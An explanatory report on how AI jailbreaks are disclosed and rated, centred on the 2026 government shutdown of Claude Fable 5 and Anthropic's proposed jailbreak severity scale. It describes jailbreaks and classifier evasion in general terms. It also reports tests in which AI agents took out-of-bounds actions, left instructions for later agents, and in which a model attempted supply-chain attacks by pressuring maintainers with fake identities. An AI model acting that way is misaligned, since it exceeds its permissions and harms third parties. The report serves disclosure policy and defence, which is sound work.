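A software vulnerability has a specific location in the code, so two people who find it can usually establish that they have found the same one. This is harder with jailbreaks because they have no fixed location and people can reword them endlessly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Any such count depends on how different two wordings must be to qualify as separate jailbreaks.

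Capabilities are a matter of degree. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one test suite, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. These results contain no single item that a catalogue could number the way it numbers a software vulnerability.

AISI counted 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, but notes that they "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One catalogue could record that week as one incident, while another could record it as 19.

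A model's name doesn't identify its version either. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, so a jailbreak that worked on "Fable 5" in June could fail in July. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already pointed out that users of a model on its maker's servers can't see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the maker has dealt with it. To act on a report, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

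For the AISI incident, the settings matter as much as the version. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access, a combination that is not available to the public.

OpenAI is plainly responsible for Astra, but responsibility is less clear in other cases. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a fix from each company. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks who should handle such a report when the flaw affects "every API consumer", meaning everyone whose software calls the model.

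Responsibility for the AISI incident is divided too. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. But AISI had set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task look unsolvable within the rules. These errors can't fully explain the actions, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempts similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

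### A capability has no patch

OpenAI could not patch Astra's ability to find flaws, because the company wants its models to have that ability so that defenders can use it. Instead, it restricted the model's network access, isolated the environments where staff test it, strengthened protection against theft and monitored what the model does. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI has since released the model, its first to reach the Critical level.

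Blocking a jailbreak also leaves the model's ability in place. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Someone may still find another technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and concedes that software flaws are generally easier to patch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades".

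However, AI developers can act much faster than most software makers. The new classifier was ready for every user of Fable 5 within three weeks of the US government's intervention, compared with about ten weeks for a typical software fix in Project Zero's trial. Developers can limit access even faster, as when OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that the model might be Critical.

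A warning can therefore report on protection, but calling the hazard "fixed" would be inaccurate. Readers need to know what a safeguard blocks, how often it succeeds, and when it was tested. The measured danger can also fall without any change to the model, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, and those tools improve.

### Copies that nobody can recall

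These measures work only while the maker controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone can then run a copy without the maker's classifiers, and the maker cannot later restrict or recall it. In 2025, AISI found that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and by February 2026 the gap had narrowed. If the pattern holds, a capability that one company now keeps behind access controls could be freely available within a year. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether published models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

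Old copies of Log4j also stay in use long after the patch, but software has a milder form of this problem. People who run an old Log4j mainly endanger their own systems, and most of them would like to be safe, whereas people who run a dangerous model can endanger everyone else, possibly on purpose.

A warning about published weights has to reach possible victims as well as users, because victims can't change the model but can patch the software it could be used to attack. An assessment is also far more useful before publication, when the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

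### Readers with nothing to install

A CVE record is most useful to an administrator who can install an update. The readers of OpenAI's August warning included governments, researchers and the general public, who had no update to install. After its own incident, AISI advised organisations to get the security basics right and be careful with outside code, which was already good advice before the incident.

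OpenAI's rating of Astra gave attackers little beyond a reason to try to steal the model or build one like it, because they could not use it either. Meanwhile, governments could ask to test Astra, and defenders had some notice that attacks might become easier. So the reasoning against scoring an unpatched software flaw, which implies that OpenAI should have withheld the rating, applies less well here.

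Companies that build products on a model can also act on a warning about it. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that controls a company's production systems. A jailbreak that is only a nuisance in the chatbot would be an emergency in the production systems, so a company using the model there can cut its permissions, much as an administrator turns off a vulnerable feature. Judging severity by how the model is used resembles the environmental metrics in CVSS, and most organisations will not do the work that either requires.

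Governments have less precise ways to respond to a severity score than system administrators do. A government that misreads a score can take a model away from everyone who uses it, whereas an administrator's mistake may waste a weekend of work.

### Little to calibrate on

The three kinds of damage that CVSS rates cover most of what goes wrong with software. They don't cover an AI agent that uses fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, unless the code gets in. Reporting schemes for AI use broader categories of harm, but these differ between schemes. Longpre and colleagues note that two of the organisations collecting AI incidents, AIAAIC and the OECD, each developed their own.

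Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and another that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that misuse happens, but not how often.

The AI Incident Database, a larger collection, is of little help with the hazards that worry governments most. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 1,130 of its incidents up to the end of 2024 and linked 320 to the AI companies they studied. Most public incidents concerned harmful content, while the companies' policies and academic research concentrated on technical attacks.

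The people who compile records of incidents like AISI's are often those whose models or tests caused them. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million that an automatic scan had picked out. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe.

According to AISI, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

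The worst AI harms are very rare or have never happened, so a critic can fairly ask what the top level of an AI severity scale would mean. The same criticism applies to CVSS, which also began with expert judgment. AI experts could compare hypothetical cases in pairs, as the CVSS committee did for version 4.0, and get a consistent ranking.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong. Researchers eventually tested CVSS against thousands of attacked flaws, and it did not do very well. Testing the top levels of an AI scale this way would require many catastrophes, but jailbreaks and minor incidents are common enough to test the lower levels if somebody records them.

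### Which AI flaws get a CVE number?

Flaws in the software around an AI model get CVE numbers like other software flaws. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities in products that build prompts without properly separating a user's text from the developer's instructions. One from October 2026 is in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Its record lists the affected versions and the releases that fix the flaw.

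Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook by the CVE Program's AI Working Group on when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE number. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the argument at more length. The company, which makes AI chips and software, would ask two questions before numbering a flaw in a model:

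- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks an AI model should almost never get its own vulnerability number, because any model that people can query without restriction is open to the same families of attack, and a number would add no information. The one possible exception it allows is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour.

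This reasoning fits Astra but is weaker for Fable 5. Amazon's technique was specific enough for Anthropic to confirm and block it with a change to one product. NVIDIA could answer that Anthropic changed a classifier, not the model, but then the CVE number could go to the product as a whole. The distinction between model and product has not always been so strict, either. Cattell and colleagues mention CVE-2019-20634, which covers an email filter whose scores an attacker could collect to build a copy of its model.

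In practice, a product's maker often decides whether a flaw gets an identification number. OpenAI (2025), which assigns these numbers to flaws in its own products, excludes jailbreaks from its policy and generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its servers. Both rules would therefore exclude a jailbreak of one of its hosted models.

The CVE Program's recent work on AI is mostly about models that find flaws in other software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on this subject in July (CVE Program, 2026). Under the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies would assign CVE IDs to flaws they discover in other makers' products.

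### Reporting the rest

Someone who finds an AI flaw that doesn't qualify for a CVE number may have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and only three of those accepted reports of it. Companies excluded AI flaws because the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable security impact or couldn't be reproduced consistently. Two said it was because they couldn't patch them.

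Cattell and colleagues proposed a replacement for the CVE definition in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer would have to set out that intent and scope in a detailed public document called a model card. Whoever finds a flaw submits example inputs and outputs, and software checks that the problem exists. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data.

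This would cover the agents in AISI's test but not Astra, whose abilities OpenAI intended. It would also cover the jailbreak if Anthropic promised in its model card to block such requests. A developer could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues describe one model's card as too sparse for their process.

In a 2026 study, Longpre and colleagues focus on the report. Longpre and others had described AI flaw reporting in 2025 as neither streamlined nor interoperable. The 2026 study compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and introduced FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields for any flaw, hazard or incident. The form produces a standard machine-readable file that the person reporting can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection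 of unfixed AI flaws that would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres tag each report so that it reaches the right people. Meta could then subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to everything affecting cybersecurity.

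Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned with what happens after a report arrives. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They found that only two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

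Even the better programmes can stop participants from disclosing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already dealt with. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy before a fix is reasonable, but these terms have no end date. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets people publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

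Developers also grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. In Gleave's experience, they listen but contest the severity of what his organisation finds. Software makers sometimes have a reason to want a high score, because it encourages customers to install a patch. AI developers have no patch for customers to install and may have advertised how well their safeguards resist attack, so most of the pressure is towards a lower rating. Both critics would benefit from more open programmes, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

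They want developers to take four steps now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and defences with one another

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer at the same time. It would play much the same role for jailbreaks as CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would help less in a case like Astra's, where the developer found the danger itself and no outsider had anything to report.

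The clearinghouse would also publish a shared record of how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Researchers would still need separate data on misuse to find out whether the severe jailbreaks did more harm.

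## What happened when a warning about Claude Fable 5 had no agreed severity?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, three days after its release, because of the jailbreak that Amazon had found. Officials considered the finding a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. They had no common scale for comparing those views, and the model stayed offline for more than two weeks.

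### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the warning as reaching the White House almost by accident. Amazon's researchers had reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that a Politico source gave a different version, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback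 on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, an official gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details, the company's side told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the models. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

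At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that imposes licence requirements on a particular company. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationalities, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

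Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic complained about this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported the same in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order had the force of a ban but included no description of the hazard and no severity rating that anyone could check.

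On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

### How serious was it?

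Amazon has not publicly rated the severity of the finding. It says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. If so, his warning was much broader than the action that followed. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so if anything it had a financial interest in playing the finding down.

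Officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Politico. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the issue "serious" but thought Anthropic should be able to resolve it easily. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level set by Mythos.

Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works only in specific circumstances. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After more testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic placed the jailbreak in the lowest of three categories, which covers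 jailbreaks that only unlock requests that are probably harmless and are blocked as a precaution. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had a strong incentive to want a low rating, but outsiders can repeat a comparison between models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, thought Amazon's report did not describe a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She argues in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that any attempt to block them would only make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier's extra false alarms lend her argument some support. She was still objecting to "trigger-happy guardrails" after the model returned.

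Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Kahn reported in Fortune on 15 June 2026 that they argued Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about the report's finding, though it is good evidence of how security teams already use AI.

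### Disputed facts and disputed ratings

Some of the disagreement was about what had happened. For instance, it was unclear for weeks whether Fable 5 had written an exploit. The Wall Street Journal reported no evidence that Amazon's researchers had obtained working exploit code, according to a summary by iClarified (2026). But people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, while Moussouris described scripts for testing patches. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and it did not confirm the exploit until 30 June.

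Other facts are still in dispute. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan adds that the evidence was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Sacks maintains that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline and a threat that nobody would explain.

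The two sides would probably have disagreed even if they had settled all the facts. Both accepted that Fable 5 had done something its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic compared the result with what anyone could already get from other models, and concluded that an attacker gained almost nothing. Officials seem to have been thinking about Mythos, the model behind the safeguards. If Mythos is uniquely dangerous, any gap in its safeguards is alarming until someone finds out how far the gap extends.

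That was a reasonable worry on 12 June, and Anthropic had encouraged it by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

A severity scale for jailbreaks could have defined in advance whether help freely available from other models raises the score, much as CVSS fixes its weights. The scale would not have shown whether a Chinese group had used the technique.

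The lack of a trusted severity rating also led Anthropic to defend itself by outlining the jailbreak technique in its public statement, and Moussouris later described it more fully. If they were right about the severity, this did little harm. With a more dangerous jailbreak, a developer in the same position would have to choose between defending itself and keeping the method secret.

### The White House talks and the CNAS proposal

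Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later Politico reported progress on a different question, in a story Business Insider also ran as *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). The two sides were working on a framework to rate security flaws in new models and guide decisions about when the government should intervene. The framework would cover how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed and its practical consequences. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, and Tom Brown, one of its founders, led the talks for the company.

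The negotiators had apparently accepted that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks, a point Anthropic had made in its defence from the start. Anthropic then developed a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in July.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own plan. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the main jobs to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The two agencies would meet model developers every month to monitor whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a central intake for jailbreak reports, which might help researchers who now get no answer from developers. For each report, they would reproduce the attack, try it on other companies'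 models, rate its severity, share the results within the government and decide what to disclose.

CNAS would rate severity on four axes. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's finding, using the public accounts.

| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field or many across several fields | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
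| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or long autonomous tasks | Unclear, but Moussouris mentions several manual steps |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere | Low if other models match it, as Anthropic's tests found |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | A few researchers at first, many more once the technique was public |

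The response would depend on the rating. For the model, it could range from blocking one technique to repairing the safeguards more widely, checking users' identities, and ending public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

The plan is sensible, especially trying each jailbreak on other models, which would have immediately tested Anthropic's main argument. But CNAS does not explain how to combine the four axes into one rating, or how high a rating must be to justify ending public access. Its choice of assessors is also awkward, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

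### Would a shared scale have changed the outcome?

The jailbreak could have been both "narrow" and "serious", because "narrow" described how many tasks it worked on and "serious" described how much it mattered. With a common scale, Anthropic would have had to state a level and its reasons, and officials would have had to say which part they disputed. If they disputed whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, running the same requests on other models would have largely answered the question.

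A scale with agreed responses would also have given the government more options. The government went from a private request to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. Anthropic could have built its new classifier while the model stayed available, perhaps with tighter limits on cybersecurity requests.

However, someone has to fill in the ratings, and on 12 June the two sides did not have the same evidence. Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence". CVSS users often disagree even when they have the same written description and no deadline, so two opposed parties with different information and only a few hours would be unlikely to agree more closely.

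Officials may also have worried more about the model as a whole than about the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). A low score for one jailbreak does not resolve that broader concern. The NSA's reported lobbying also suggests that the concern went beyond the jailbreak, since it began before Amazon's finding reached the White House.

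Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic had recently given Mythos access to about 50 more organisations than the administration had approved. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's Fable model*, one source thought the escalation might have had more to do with this relationship than with the security risk. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If the company's attitude was the trigger, agreed response times might have helped, because both sides would have known what taking a report seriously required.

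The two sides also had no assessor they both trusted. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who advises the Commerce Department on technical matters, but an official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Kessler told the committee that CAISI handles such assessments and that other departments had not done a review and did not need to. Anthropic reports that CAISI has since tested the old and new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. That assessment fits poorly with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

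A severity scale alone would probably not have prevented the 12 June order, because officials were worried about more than the jailbreak and nothing required them to wait for a score. But it could well have shortened the shutdown if the two sides had chosen an assessor beforehand and given it access to Amazon's report.

The government is now setting up a voluntary process to examine powerful models before release, under an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the shutdown. In August the White House decided not to publish the framework for this process, and only companies that may take part will know the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework covers whole models, not individual jailbreaks, but outsiders will again be unable to check how officials decide that a model is dangerous.

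## How does the proposed jailbreak severity scale work?

Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rates a jailbreak on five levels, mainly by how much it gives attackers beyond what they can already get elsewhere. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft at the start of July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back online. It worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to secure their software. The scale is meant to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms, which they failed to do in June.

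The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low severity), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would have no CJS level.

### What is Fable 5 supposed to block?

Any rating of a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards should stop. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means the same assistance helps both attackers and defenders.

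| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
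| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, with some false alarms |

A jailbreak that unlocks only low-risk requests gets past the classifier but gives an attacker little help. A request to find a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. The CJS scale uses almost the same test.

A developer can also change what counts as a jailbreak by changing what its model blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the newer model lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so some requests that needed a jailbreak on Fable 5 no longer need one. This complicates comparisons between companies, because a developer that blocks very little has few jailbreaks to rate.

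### Four scores and a sum

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | Question | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
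| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

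The descriptions for ease of weaponization come from a shorter version of the criteria that Anthropic published on 30 June, as quoted by Resilient Cyber. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports a middle step for discoverability, which covers techniques a tester could find with standard effort.

Capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak's output would help a professional hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter weeks to operate but produces something no hacker could have made alone would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a model lists many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

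The calculation has four steps:

1. Score capability gain. If it is 0, stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Raise that level if the total seems to understate the danger. Nobody may lower it.

The draft describes the levels as logarithmic in spirit, which helps explain why it adds the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point on any axis doubled the danger. A jailbreak that scored three points higher in total would then be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as dangerous. Adding scores on a scale like this amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities: what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use and how many people can get it.

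The analogy fails at zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero but adding zero changes nothing. The stop rule fixes this by preventing a technique that gives attackers nothing new from getting a high total just because it is broad, easy and public. A zero on any other axis only means the bottom of the range, so scoring continues.

Adding scores also allows very different jailbreaks to tie. If assessors use whole numbers, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four axes. The first gives experts a dangerous new ability but works on only one flaw, is hard to use and remains secret, while the second helps a little with several things. CVSS has the same weakness, and the old objection to its arithmetic also applies here, because nobody has measured whether a point of breadth is worth a point of capability gain.

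Anthropic's examples include both ends of the scale. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

### Raising a level but never lowering it

Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
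- The jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model, so a remedy will take a long time.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings into something materially worse.

The first reason applies to the example jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else, so an assessor could rate it well above its provisional level.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it, so a developer that dislikes the result can't argue it down. The developer can still choose a lower score on one of the axes, where most of the judgment lies. The discretion to raise a level also makes levels harder to compare, because one CJS-3 may come from the total and another from an assessor's decision to raise a CJS-2. Anthropic's draft does not require assessors to publish anything like the CVSS vector string, though a label such as "CJS-3, raised from CJS-2" and the four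 scores behind it would fit on one line.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the date affects a rating. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in three cases, two set in December 2021 and one in the present. For the 2021 cases, it assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
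| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Large | Zero |
| CJS level | Higher | CJS-0 |
| CVSS version 3.1 base score of the flaw | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The CVSS base score for the Log4j flaw stays at 10.0 because it describes the flaw itself, which hasn't changed. Anyone still running an unprotected copy of the old version is as easy to attack as in 2021. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbroken model adds to the tools attackers already have. Those tools improve, so the level can fall even if nobody changes the model.

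A CJS level therefore needs a date, sometimes exact to the day. An assessor who rated the jailbreak on 9 December 2021 would have had to rate it again the next day, when the CVE record came out and CISA listed the flaw as under attack. Most baselines will change more slowly, but each new model or scanner that attackers can use may make older capability-gain scores too high.

The ban on lowering a level must apply only within a single assessment, or the present-day Log4Shell case could not be rated zero. The draft sets no schedule for reassessment. Until there is one, a published level should at least come with the date, the version of the model and its safeguards, and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

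### Problems with the moving baseline

The stop rule would probably have settled the June dispute about Amazon's finding in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, however worrying it looked. That is convenient for Anthropic, which published the rule within weeks of losing its model because the opposite view prevailed. The rule is still reasonable, because an attacker who can get the same help from a weaker model has no need to jailbreak Fable 5.

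A harder problem is that the rule penalises careful demonstrations. A responsible researcher will want to test a jailbreak on an old, public flaw to avoid producing a new weapon. But scanners and other models can already find old flaws, so the demonstration shows no capability gain. To earn a higher score, the researcher has to get the model to do something new, which is what everyone hopes to avoid. And a model that finds Log4Shell today may be recalling it from its training data, so the result is weak evidence that it could find a similar flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

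Assessors could partly avoid this by testing the model on patched flaws that were disclosed after its training data ends, which for Fable 5.1 is June 2026. They could then compare how many of these flaws the jailbroken model finds with how many other models find, instead of looking only at the examples in the finder's report.

It is also unclear which tools belong in the baseline. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its subtitle describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model". Suppose two equally capable models each have a jailbreak that unlocks the same attack. If an assessor counts each jailbroken model as an existing tool when rating the other's jailbreak, both jailbreaks score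 zero, even though blocking both would take the ability away from attackers. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline but does not make clear whether these include models that need a jailbreak.

The emphasis on experts could also be a problem, since the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in autumn 2026 were not novel. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners carry out ordinary attacks might score low on capability gain because professionals would learn nothing from it. In Mitchell's broader account of the draft, the axis also covers a material reduction in the expertise, time or resources an attack needs. Assessors could read the axis either way, and examples of low-effort, high-volume attacks would help them agree.

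### Publication raises the score

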